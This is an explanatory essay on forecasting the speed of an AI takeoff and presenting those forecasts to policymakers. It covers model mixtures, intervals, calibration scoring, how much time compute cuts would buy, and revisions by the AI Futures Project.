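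The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo kept his median start date and widened the distribution on both sides. For takeoff, he moved some probability from the slow end to the fast end. Two people using the same model with different settings therefore adjusted the start date in different ways but takeoff speed in similar ways.

An unknown error is a reason to widen the interval, since it could go either way. To justify moving the median, a forecaster should be able to name what the model leaves out and say which way it would move the estimate. Lifland's takeoff adjustment mostly passes this test. Others can check it by running the Full Takeoff Model, which includes AI's effect on hardware, with that effect switched off to see how much the takeoff lengthens. Publishing the size of each adjustment separately lets the forecaster remove it when a later version of the model includes the missing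 mechanism, so that the effect isn't counted twice.

### Mixing models with weights

A forecaster who finds several models plausible can weight and combine them. The easiest way is to pool runs in proportion to the weights, so that a model with a weight of 70% supplies 70% of the runs, then calculate the median and interval from the pooled runs. This works only if all the models measure takeoff between the same milestones.

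Probabilities for a fixed threshold are simple to combine, since the mixture's probability is the weighted average. For example, someone who gave equal weight to Davidson's two sets of figures for AGI's training requirement would assign about a 33% chance to a takeoff under one year, 60% to one under three years and 85% to one under ten. Their median would be about two years.

Medians and percentiles don't average in this way. Suppose a forecaster wants to know how long takeoff would last with compute frozen. One model, with a weight of 80%, gives a median of four years. Another, with a weight of 20%, has progress stall before superintelligence, so its answer is "never" and can't be averaged with four years. In the pooled runs, the median is the value that 62.5% of the first model's runs fall below, because 62.5% of 80% is half of the total. The top of the 80% interval is "never".

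Any weight above 10% on the stalling model makes the top of the interval infinite, however narrow the other model's range is. A forecaster who puts 9% on it can still publish a finite range, but one who puts 11% on it can't, although they hardly disagree. A slowdown factor is meaningless if the frozen company stalls, so the forecaster would have to give the chance of a stall separately, then give the median and interval for the cases in which takeoff finishes.

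There are no past takeoffs to base the weights on, so they are a matter of judgement. Weighting every model equally is a bad method because it can overcount one view of AI progress. If three of the four models in a mixture use the same growth law and similar ranges, that view gets 75% of the total weight. A better approach is to decide first how plausible it is that AI labour can make up for missing compute, then divide the weight for each answer among the models that assume it. The forecaster should also publish each model's result next to the mixture, so that readers who prefer different weights can recalculate it.

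## Presenting the estimate to a decision-maker

A minister or company board will rarely read a takeoff model. They will see a sentence or two and perhaps a graph, so the forecaster has to decide which numbers to include and how confidently to present them.

### The dispute over false precision

In the comments on Davidson and Houlden's paper, the reader who questioned the 3x to 30x range for improving on the brain's learning algorithm also complained that the model seemed "far more detailed than its inputs are known". The paper was 40 pages long, with a Monte Carlo simulation and growth equations from economics, yet some of its main inputs were guesses from five lab employees. The critic had no objection to crude estimates if their authors kept stressing how crude they were. But the announcement had promised to show "exactly how dramatic" the intelligence explosion would be, and the critic,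 who had spent hours on the paper, worried that some people who wouldn't do so might base important decisions on it.

Davidson replied that the model was only four lines of code. The paper was long because he had estimated each input from several angles, and using fewer would have made the estimates worse. With explicit equations, readers can see what his assumptions imply and replace the ones they reject. He had to choose ranges anyway, so simulating them added no new guesses. He also said the paper did contain evidence about the size of the explosion. For example, *r* may already be below 1 when AI takes over research, and progress would then soon slow down.

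Some results barely depend on a calculation's least accurate input, which weakens another commenter's argument that a calculation is only as accurate as that input and that a frank guess would be better. A reader in the same thread noticed that the high ends of Davidson's ranges for improving on human learning added up to 14 orders of magnitude, not the 12 he had written. Davidson's simulation had used 10, so he reran it with 16. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years in one year rose from about 15% to about 25%, and the chance of fifteen years in four months rose from roughly zero to 10%.

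The reader could find that mistake only because the numbers were explicit, but the rerun also supports the critic. Only one of the paper's two headline probabilities depends heavily on its most speculative input, yet the summary presented both in the same sentence with the same "~". Davidson accepted part of the criticism. He removed "exactly", added a warning about guesswork above the summary, and labelled the limits of software "a massive remaining uncertainty". An earlier draft had more caveats, but reviewers had called them excessive.

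The most important qualification belongs in the headline sentence, because people repeat that sentence without its footnotes. When AI 2027 was released, 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year, but his median had moved to 2028. The forecasters disclosed this in the site's first footnote and were surprised by how much the difference later mattered to people. One of them conceded that they probably should have made their uncertainty about timelines clearer at release. A critic of AI 2027 doubted that extra disclaimers would help at all, arguing that the academic look and detailed story contradicted them and that most people never reached the research pages.

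### What experiments on communicating uncertainty found

Forecasters may be able to admit uncertainty without losing much of their audience's trust. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden, Freeman and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, using facts about topics such as immigration and global warming. Participants saw a number alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal statement that it was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the researchers had used words instead of a range.

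This is a good reason to write "3.5x to 8x" instead of "about 6x, though this is uncertain". But those experiments mostly concerned facts that someone had measured. For takeoff, readers also need to know how good the evidence behind the range is.

Schneider, Freeman, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2021) studied that problem in *The Effects of Quality of Evidence Communication on Perception of Public Health Information about COVID-19*. They showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about how well eye protection prevents infection. Some versions rated the evidence as high or low quality, while others gave no rating. People who saw "low" trusted the information less. Those who saw no rating responded much like those who saw "high". If the same is true of takeoff forecasts, a forecaster who doesn't mention the quality of the evidence leaves readers to assume it is good, which is close to what Davidson's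 critic feared.

### Likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means an outcome has at least a 66% chance, and "very likely" means at least 90%. The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, and reflects the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence.

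The two ends of a range can have different confidence levels. In its 2021 report, the IPCC judged it very likely that climate sensitivity lies between 2°C and 5°C, with high confidence in the lower end but only medium confidence in the upper end. A forecaster could report the slowdown from a tenfold compute cut in the same way. They can be fairly confident that the slowdown factor isn't much above 10, because that limit doesn't depend on the model. The lower end deserves low confidence because it depends on how much research needs experiment compute, which modellers estimated by polling researchers.

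A confidence rating is useful even if the probability already includes every doubt, because it shows how much the estimate could change with new evidence. Suppose two forecasters both give 60%. After reading the same new study, one who has already weighed a lot of evidence would move to 58%, while one who is guessing would move to 30%. A decision-maker who can wait for better evidence needs to know which kind of estimate they have.

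The IPCC's verbal labels are less worth copying. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014), Budescu, Por, Broomell and colleagues asked people in 24 countries what the labels meant. People took them to mean less extreme probabilities than the IPCC intended, but came closer when the numbers appeared beside the words. A forecaster should therefore write "a 60% chance (low confidence)" and leave out "likely".

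### Interval width, rounding and graphs

An 80% interval and a 90% interval can describe the same belief, although the 90% interval looks more cautious. If the slowdown factor roughly follows a lognormal distribution, 3.5x to 8x at 80% becomes about 3x to 9x at 90%. People who set intervals by intuition often ignore this difference. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) found in *When 90% Confidence Intervals Are 50% Certain* that the width of people's intervals hardly changed with the confidence level requested. An 80% interval is the better default for takeoff because readers can compare it with most published forecasts, which also use 80%. If a one-in-twenty outcome matters to the decision, the forecaster can describe it separately.

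Rounding matters because people treat precision as a sign of knowledge. *Show Me the Numbers* (Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer, 2014) found that people think someone who gives a more precise number is more confident in it. A simulated median of 5.83x should therefore be reported as "about 6x", and Davidson and Houlden were right to round 57% to "~60%".

But the forecaster should check how rounding affects the quantity that matters. Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal for an international slowdown, governments would locate the world's AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the project's estimate that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. The danger comes from the 1.5% they would miss. Rounding 98.5% to 99% would cut that share by a third, and rounding to 100% would remove it. It is better to report that governments would miss about 1.5% of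 the chips, preferably with a range.

If there is room for a graph, it should show the whole distribution. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (2018), Fernandes, Walls, Munson and colleagues had people decide when to leave for a bus. People did best with graphs that showed the possible arrival times as 50 dots, earning 97% of the best possible payoff, about five percentage points more than people who saw only a single predicted time. Cumulative curves, which show the chance that the bus has arrived by each moment, worked nearly as well. Both worked better than written probabilities, whose usefulness depended on which probability the researchers chose to give.

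A cumulative curve suits takeoff estimates because a planner can look up the chance that takeoff will finish by any deadline. If some runs never finish, the curve levels off below 100%, and the gap is the chance of a stall. In text, the median, two percentiles and the probability of whichever threshold matters most are a reasonable substitute.

### Thresholds that match the decision

A planner usually needs to know whether there will be enough time for a particular task. For example, *Introducing Plan A* reports that technology for monitoring data centres under a treaty would take one to two years to prepare. The table gives the chance that takeoff would end before such work was finished if both began at the same time. The one-year and three-year figures are Davidson's and Lifland's own. The two-year figures assume that probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between one and three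 years.

| Work needed after takeoff starts | Davidson, 2023 | Lifland, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One year, such as a long safety test or the fastest monitoring schedule | 25% | 30% |
| Two years, such as the slower monitoring schedule | about 40% | about 50% |
| Three years, such as a treaty that takes a year to negotiate and two to put in place | 50% | 60% |

The forecasters use different start and end points, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. But both imply that if governments wait for takeoff to begin before developing monitoring technology, they have a substantial chance of finishing too late.

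The probabilities may even be too low for this purpose. A treaty would have to take effect before AI became dangerous, which could happen well before the end of takeoff. A forecaster who knows which capability worries the planner should use that capability as the end milestone, even if that means rerunning the model.

### Years gained by a compute cut

One reader of the July 2026 compute-cut estimate asked what "6x slower" meant in actual time. Another reader had modelled military strikes that removed 90% of the leading lab's present and future compute, along with an attack on the AI supply chain. In that model, the attacks delayed superintelligence by about 7.5 years, or by six months if the strikes came shortly before the training of a superintelligence would have finished.

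For a cut at the start of takeoff, the time gained is (*N* − 1) × *D*, where *D* is the default duration with compute frozen, because that is the baseline for *N*. Most published durations assume that compute keeps growing, so using them would understate the gain.

The three cases below are illustrative, not the output of any model:

| Case | Default duration, in years | *N* | Duration with the cut, in years | Years gained |
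|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Middle | 1.5 | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Slow | 5 | 8 | 40 | 35 |

The short duration goes with the small *N* because both can result from a low difficulty exponent β. If software stays easy to improve, AI research accelerates quickly and takeoff is short. A company that loses compute can then also make up for more of the loss with better algorithms, so *N* is small. The cut therefore gains the least time when takeoff is shortest.

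A forecaster who reports the two medians separately hides the link between duration and slowdown. A planner who sees "about 1.5 years" and "about 6x" will multiply them and expect 7.5 extra years. The intervals don't help much, because the planner can't tell which end of one goes with which end of the other. If the three cases are equally likely, the chance of gaining only 1.25 years is one in three when duration and slowdown are fully linked, but one in nine when they are independent.

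The average gain is also a poor guide. It is almost 15 years in this example, but most of that comes from the slow case, where the world already had five years and extra time is least needed.

In a real model, the link would be weaker. How quickly AI improves at choosing experiments strongly affects the duration but mostly cancels out of *N*. If takeoff lasts half a year for that reason and *N* is still 6, the cut gains 2.5 years. The forecaster should calculate the gain within each run, then report the median and interval for both the gain and *N*.

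### Planning for the 10th percentile

Suppose a government wants takeoff to last at least three years so that a safety programme can finish. A tenfold cut gives it nine years in the middle case, far more than it needs, but only 1.75 years in the fast case.

The slowdown formula also works for other cuts if the size of the cut replaces the 10. In the middle case, takeoff has to become twice as long, which takes a 2.4-fold cut. In the fast case, it has to become six times as long, which takes a 27-fold cut because *N* responds less to compute there. A government that planned for the median would leave companies with about 40% of their compute, while one that planned for the fast case would leave them with less than 4%.

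To compare these choices, we treat the three cases as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. We assign made-up losses of 100 units to a failed safety programme, 5 to a 2.4-fold cut and 20 to a 27-fold cut.

| Policy | Cost of the cut | Chance that the programme runs out of time | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 0 | about 80% | 80 |
| 2.4-fold cut, sized for the median | 5 | 50% | 55 |
| 27-fold cut, sized for the 10th percentile | 20 | 10% | 30 |

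A cut just large enough for the median case fails in half the cases. The larger cut costs 15 more but lowers the chance of failure by 40 percentage points, so it is better whenever failure costs more than 37.5. If failure cost only 30, the expected losses would be 24, 20 and 23, and the government should plan for the median.

The same reasoning applies to setting a deadline. If each year late is nine times as bad as each year early, the best deadline is the 10th percentile of takeoff duration. The median is best only if a year late and a year early are equally bad.

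The 10th percentile is less reliable than the median. Davidson's adjustments barely moved his median but lowered his 10th percentile from 0.8 years to 0.3. A planner who intends to act on that percentile should ask for the adjusted figure and the reasons for the adjustment. A severe cut might also have drawbacks that aren't in the table, such as making companies or countries more likely to cheat.

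### Slowdown estimates in Plan A

Plan A is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to develop superintelligence slowly. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, government action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen told Axios (*First look*) that development would take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

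Larsen's comparison implies a slowdown factor of about ten, which a tenfold compute cut probably wouldn't achieve. If takeoff would last one year by default, the July 2026 interval implies that it would last 3.5 to 8 years with the cut. The lower part of that range is more plausible if takeoff is fast because software is easy to improve. A government that wants takeoff to last a decade would need a deeper cut or direct limits on what companies train.

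Plan A relies on such limits. Companies would scale up slowly under shared safety rules. In their write-up of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox describe a pause in the mid-2030s, once AI outperforms top human experts. One of the plan's authors has argued for building more compute during the slowdown, so that companies have enough to use safer but less efficient methods.

The slowdown factor can help measure the danger this creates. If the deal allowed compute to grow tenfold and then collapsed, the rest of takeoff would go about six times faster than with the original compute. This author calls the extra compute "dry tinder" and proposes putting American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where each side could destroy its own before the other seized them.

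The same author cites a co-author's estimate of a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. If that risk is the same every year and either outcome ends the slowdown, a planned ten-year slowdown lasts 7.2 years on average. A planner who counted all ten years would overestimate the benefit.

The author doesn't think that years gained are the right goal anyway, and gives these personal probabilities of a great future:

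| Policy | Probability of a great future |
|---|---|
| Ten-year slowdown following Plan A, well executed | 95% |
| Ten-year slowdown using only harsh compute caps | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

The first two policies gain the same ten years, but their probabilities differ by 45 percentage points. In the author's view, the amount of time gained matters less than whether people use it for safety research on the right kinds of AI, with help from AI itself. An early pause could leave the world worse off if it used up political support and the research didn't apply to later systems. This is a good reason to give decision-makers an estimate of how much useful safety work a policy would produce, as well as how much time it would gain.

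These probabilities have no ranges, and the forecasters don't seem to agree on them. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even under Plan A. That leaves at most an 85% chance of a great future. The 95% estimate assumes good execution, which may explain some of the gap. The authors also give a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A happens. A reader would need to know whether that range reflects disagreement among them or shared uncertainty.

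### A model statement

The July 2026 compute-cut headline gave a median slowdown of about 6x and an "80% CI" of 3.5x to 8x. Here is a version for someone who has never seen the model:

> Suppose an AI company permanently loses 90% of its R&D compute during takeoff. It would then take about 6 times as long to reach any higher level of AI capability as it would if the company had kept its compute but stopped adding to it. The model gives an 80% chance that the factor is between 3.5 and 8. This assumes that the company cuts experiments, automated researchers and training equally, and that it would have completed takeoff without the cut. Most of the range comes from uncertainty about how fast AI software is improving today. The true slowdown is probably somewhat larger, because the model assumes the company never has to train a new system from scratch. Confidence in the estimate is low because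 only some of the inputs are based on data, the rest come from polls and guesses, and the range doesn't allow for errors in the model's equations.

The statement attributes the 80% interval to the model because the forecaster published no separate interval for their own view. It doesn't give a percentage for how much of the estimate rests on judgement, because that figure would be another guess. Readers can learn more from knowing which inputs are based on data.

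A one-sentence summary should include the baseline and the range: "Losing 90% of its compute would probably make an AI company's takeoff 3.5 to 8 times as long as freezing its compute would, though much of this estimate is based on judgement." A planner considering the cut also needs to know how many years it would gain, calculated run by run, and the chance that it would gain fewer than the policy requires.

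## Checking an interval against events

A forecaster is well calibrated if their 80% intervals contain the truth about 80% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts. With only ten, someone whose 80% intervals contain the truth only half the time would still get at least eight right about 5% of the time, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get six or fewer right about 12% of the time.

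Good calibration doesn't make intervals useful. A forecaster could answer eight questions out of ten with "between zero and infinity", answer the other two with ranges that can't be right, and be perfectly calibrated. The interval score prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses:

score = (*U* − *L*) + (2/α) × *M*

*U* and *L* are the upper and lower ends of the interval, and *M* is how far outside it the outcome falls, or zero if the outcome is inside. α is the probability the forecaster assigns to outcomes outside the interval. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each unit of *M* adds 10 to the score, and lower scores are better.

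With a multiplier of 10, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true 10th and 90th percentiles. Raising the upper end by one day always adds one day to the score for width, but cuts the penalty by ten days if the outcome is above the new upper end. The change therefore lowers the expected score only if the chance of such an outcome is more than 10%. The same reasoning applies to the lower end.

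### Scoring two forecasts of the same takeoff

Davidson published two 80% intervals for the time from 20% to 100% automation of the economy. His simulation gave 0.8 to 12.5 years, and his own view was 0.3 to 20 years. The table scores both intervals against three possible outcomes, first using durations in years and then using their natural logarithms.

| Actual takeoff | Narrow, in years | Wide, in years | Narrow, in logs | Wide, in logs |
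|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 years | 14.7 | 19.7 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| 3 years | 11.7 | 19.7 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 15 years | 36.7 | 19.7 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

If takeoff lasts three years, both intervals contain the outcome and the narrow one scores better. If it lasts 15 years, the narrow interval misses and scores worse. If it lasts six months, the narrow interval misses by less than four months, so it still scores better when the score is in years, but it scores much worse on the logarithmic scale. Fast takeoffs leave the least time to react, so the logarithmic scale is the better choice, and the forecaster should commit to it before the outcome is known.

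The score doesn't work for an interval with no finite upper end, such as the AI 2027 forecast's "after 2100". Threshold probabilities from those forecasts are easier to score. The Brier score for each one is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). Lifland's 60% for a takeoff under three years would score 0.16 if takeoff is that fast and 0.36 if it isn't.

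### How little one takeoff can test

The first completed takeoff will provide only one result to score, which is useful evidence of a forecaster's calibration but far from proof. Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be well calibrated or to give 80% intervals that contain the truth only 40% of the time. If the forecaster's 80% interval contains the outcome, the reader's probability that the forecaster is well calibrated rises from 50% to 67%. If the interval misses, it falls to 25%.

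Intervals for ten milestones within the same takeoff don't provide ten independent tests of a forecaster. If the returns to software research are much higher than the forecaster thought, all ten milestones will probably arrive early, so the ten misses would have a single cause.

A slowdown factor is even harder to check, because it compares two versions of the same company. If a government cut a company's compute tenfold, observers would see how long takeoff lasted, but they would need a model to estimate how long it would have lasted without the cut.

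Forecasters therefore have to test the inputs and the predictions that come due before takeoff ends. AI companies have much of the relevant data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists what companies could publish, including how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models. One suggestion that would take little effort is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help estimate how strongly research depends on experiment compute, which largely determines whether a 3.5x slowdown is realistic.

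It will also be possible to check some forecasts of acceleration itself fairly soon. In a METR study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 8%.

### Is AI progress already self-sustaining?

Cunningham and colleagues also worked out how much AI would have to help with research for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or compute. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

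return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms > 1

The first is close to *r*, the ratio of software growth to growth in research effort. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI labour grows in proportion to software. The second and third replace that assumption with things researchers could measure.

The calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In the calibration, algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow about threefold a year, so the return to research is 1. Multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 ECI points. Acceleration therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

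Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Evidence from early 2025 didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster, but Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in the spring of 2026. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops "are not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, but seem to be getting stronger.

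That conclusion depends on the rate of software progress. Repeating the calculation across Anson Ho's range of 2x to 50x a year gives these thresholds:

| Software progress per year | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2x | 24% |
| 3x | 15% |
| 10x | 7% |
| 50x | 4% |

The 9% is already above the threshold at Ho's central estimate of 10x, but it is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and it measures how much faster people work, when labour is only one input to research. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has a one-third weight in research, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point, which is below every threshold in the table.

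Progress was therefore probably not self-sustaining on average over those 16 points, though the latest points may be worth much more than the first ones. In METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A forecaster could reasonably use the paper to put less weight on high present-day values of *r*, but not to rule out values above 1 later.

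Anthropic's own assessment supports the same conclusion. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the company concluded that the model didn't cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI, and was "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers. This is evidence against runs in which research was already many times faster by mid-2026, but we can infer little from it about the speed-up once AI replaces the researchers.

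Outsiders can't fully check such assessments. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a nonpublic document that included results from its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Forecasters without access to that document have to rely on Anthropic's summary and METR's review.

### Coding uplift as an early test

Coding uplift is how many times faster engineers produce software with AI than without it. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project made uplift its preferred basis for forecasting the Automated Coder. The forecasters found it easier to say what level of uplift corresponds to full coding automation than what time horizon does.

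The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows results for different values of his first two inputs.

| Current uplift | Doubling time | Months until 20x |
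|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 5 months | 44 |
| 2x | 5 months | 21 |
| 4x | 5 months | 13 |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 9 |

The 1.04x is the bottom of a range from a METR study, and Kokotajlo treats it as roughly a lower bound. METR thought the study's results were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The 4x comes from the Anthropic staff survey and is probably too high. Switching between these two figures changes the forecast by two and a half years, while changing the Automated Coder's uplift from 20x to the full model's 32x adds less than four months. A good measurement of current uplift would be far more useful than further argument about the threshold.

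Coding uplift is a weaker test of takeoff speed. The AI Futures Project puts current ECI growth at 15 points a year. At that rate, by Kokotajlo's numbers, each point makes coding about 5.5% faster now and about 10% faster by the time the Automated Coder arrives. Both figures are below the 15% threshold, and coding is only part of research. On these numbers, better coding alone wouldn't sustain an acceleration, which fits the AI Futures Project's view that a fast takeoff usually also needs better research taste.

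Early evidence about taste is therefore more useful for forecasting takeoff. In the August update, Halstead reported preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which is evaluating AI's research taste. Claude Opus 5 appeared to be about level with human experts on tasks with checkable answers. Based on the forthcoming evaluation, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, while Kokotajlo kept his at 3. AI may improve fastest on tasks with checkable answers, so the result could overstate its taste in open-ended research.

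### How AI 2027 has fared

AI 2027 contained enough dated predictions for its forecasters to measure how fast events were moving compared with the scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace and found that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The results varied a lot between measures. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was only 74.5%. Forecasters in a separate survey also predicted too high a score, expecting 88% by the end of 2025 when the actual score was 81%.

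The 65% also depends on how the forecasters combined the measures. They averaged within categories such as compute and revenue before combining the categories. The mean of the individual predictions would have been 75%, and the median 84%. They preferred 65% because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned compute, which they considered less informative than AI's abilities.

An error in a graph changed one grade. METR's time-horizon measurements were advancing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the old model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, which is slightly ahead of schedule. Against the erroneous curve the forecasters originally published, the pace was only 0.66, or about a third too slow.

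The grade for AI's effect on research had a different problem, an inaccurate starting point. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high, because METR hadn't yet published a trial in which developers worked more slowly with AI. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. Suppose a forecaster predicts that AI's contribution will rise from a 10% speed-up to 40%, but it actually rises from 3% to 12%. The contribution has quadrupled as predicted, but measured from the assumed starting point, it has only risen from 10% to 12%.

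By August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90% and used about 75% for its calculations. But it had removed some older predictions, including its poor predictions of mid-2025 benchmark scores, and started grading public and internal research speed-ups separately. So readers can't tell from the two headline figures how much of the increase came from faster progress.

None of these grades tests an interval, because they compare events with a single path. Lifland explained on AXRP that the scenario's dates roughly followed Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. At a 75% pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. That is close enough to the scenario to count in its favour, but it can't show whether the forecasters' ranges were too narrow.

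### Accuracy on timelines and accuracy on takeoff speed

Forecasters can be right about when takeoff starts and wrong about how long it lasts, because the two depend on different inputs. Trends in time horizon, coding uplift and compute largely determine the start date. The duration depends more on research taste, how quickly ideas get harder to find, and the limits of software.

The AI 2027 grading shows the danger of applying one record to progress both before and after full coding automation. Slowing the scenario to 65% of its pace makes its one-year takeoff run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the AI Futures Project got mid-2028 to mid-2030. That two-year takeoff was twice as long as Kokotajlo's median at the time. He had no strong reason to change his view, since a slower approach to full coding automation doesn't show that progress afterwards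 will be slower by the same proportion.

Early acceleration can also stop. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI system that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI researchers can improve. If each accounts for half of the computation, making the improvable one ten times more efficient makes the whole system 82% more efficient. Another tenfold improvement adds only 9%. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first gain would greatly overestimate the speed of takeoff.

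Benchmark forecasts are an imperfect guide even to timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone may expect human-level AI to take a long time because they think benchmarks measure it poorly, not because they expect scores to rise slowly. That person could predict every score correctly and still be wrong about when human-level AI will arrive.

In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the project's model less on takeoff speed than on timelines, and didn't trust it much on timelines either. If the model's predictions for the next two years are accurate, forecasters should trust its timelines more, but they should narrow its takeoff interval only if those predictions tested an input that affects takeoff.

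### Publishing a revision

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The announcement, which Kokotajlo (2026) posted, lists the main reasons, and the August update lists further changes to the model. They are of several different kinds:

| Date | Change | Kind of change | Direct effect |
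|---|---|---|---|
| April | Results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | New evidence | Earlier start |
| April | Time horizon's doubling time cut from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5 | New evidence, new tests and reanalysis | Earlier start |
| April | Kokotajlo's required time horizon cut from 3 years to 1 | Judgement | Earlier start |
| August | Software improvements require training before they take effect | Changed equation | Slower takeoff |
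| August | Lifland's estimate of growth in research taste raised | New evidence | Faster takeoff |
| August | Code no longer assumes that AI has had no effect on research so far | Corrected approximation | Later start |
| August | Forecasts explicitly assume no deliberate slowdown | Clarified question | Old and new dates may not be comparable |

Readers also need to know the size of each effect in the list. They can check the third row by hand. Reducing the required time horizon from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months if each doubling takes four months. Over a third of Kokotajlo's shift in April could therefore have come from a judgement about what an Automated Coder needs, although the impressive performance of Claude Opus 4.6 prompted that judgement.

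The August takeoff changes partly cancel. Someone who saw only the final median might conclude that little had happened, when one change to the equations had slowed takeoff and new evidence had made it faster. Forecasters can avoid this by rerunning the model after each step and publishing the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles every time:

1. Reproduce the old forecast with the old code and inputs.
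2. Correct any errors.
3. Add the new evidence.
4. Change the equations.
5. Apply adjustments by judgement.

The order in which the forecaster changes the inputs affects how much each one seems to matter. In the compute-cut formula, raising ζ from 0.4 to 0.65 and β from 0.12 to 0.69 increases the slowdown from 2.9x to 6.2x. ζ accounts for 2.0 of that increase if it is changed first and 1.8 if it is changed second. That difference is small, but when inputs interact strongly, the forecaster should publish the results for both orders. If the milestones or conditions have also changed, the forecaster should present the result as a new forecast and update the old one separately.

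It also helps to say in advance what would change the forecast. Replying to a reader of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, one of the forecasters said that a clearly accelerating time-horizon trend would be a reason to expect much shorter timelines, and that a solid trend in coding uplift would be a significantly better guide than time horizons. The project adopted uplift as its main method a few months later, and readers could see from this reply that the forecasters hadn't chosen it merely because they liked the answer.

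A revision can widen an interval. The AI Futures Project told another reader that a year of new data should reduce its uncertainty on average, but that evidence for a later date might increase it. Compute and staff will probably grow more slowly in later years, so the same uncertainty about how much progress remains gives a wider range of dates.

Every published interval, including abandoned ones, should stay online with its date and model version. Otherwise, a forecaster who revises every few months could be scored only on the last interval before the outcome, when the forecast is easy and the warning is of little use.
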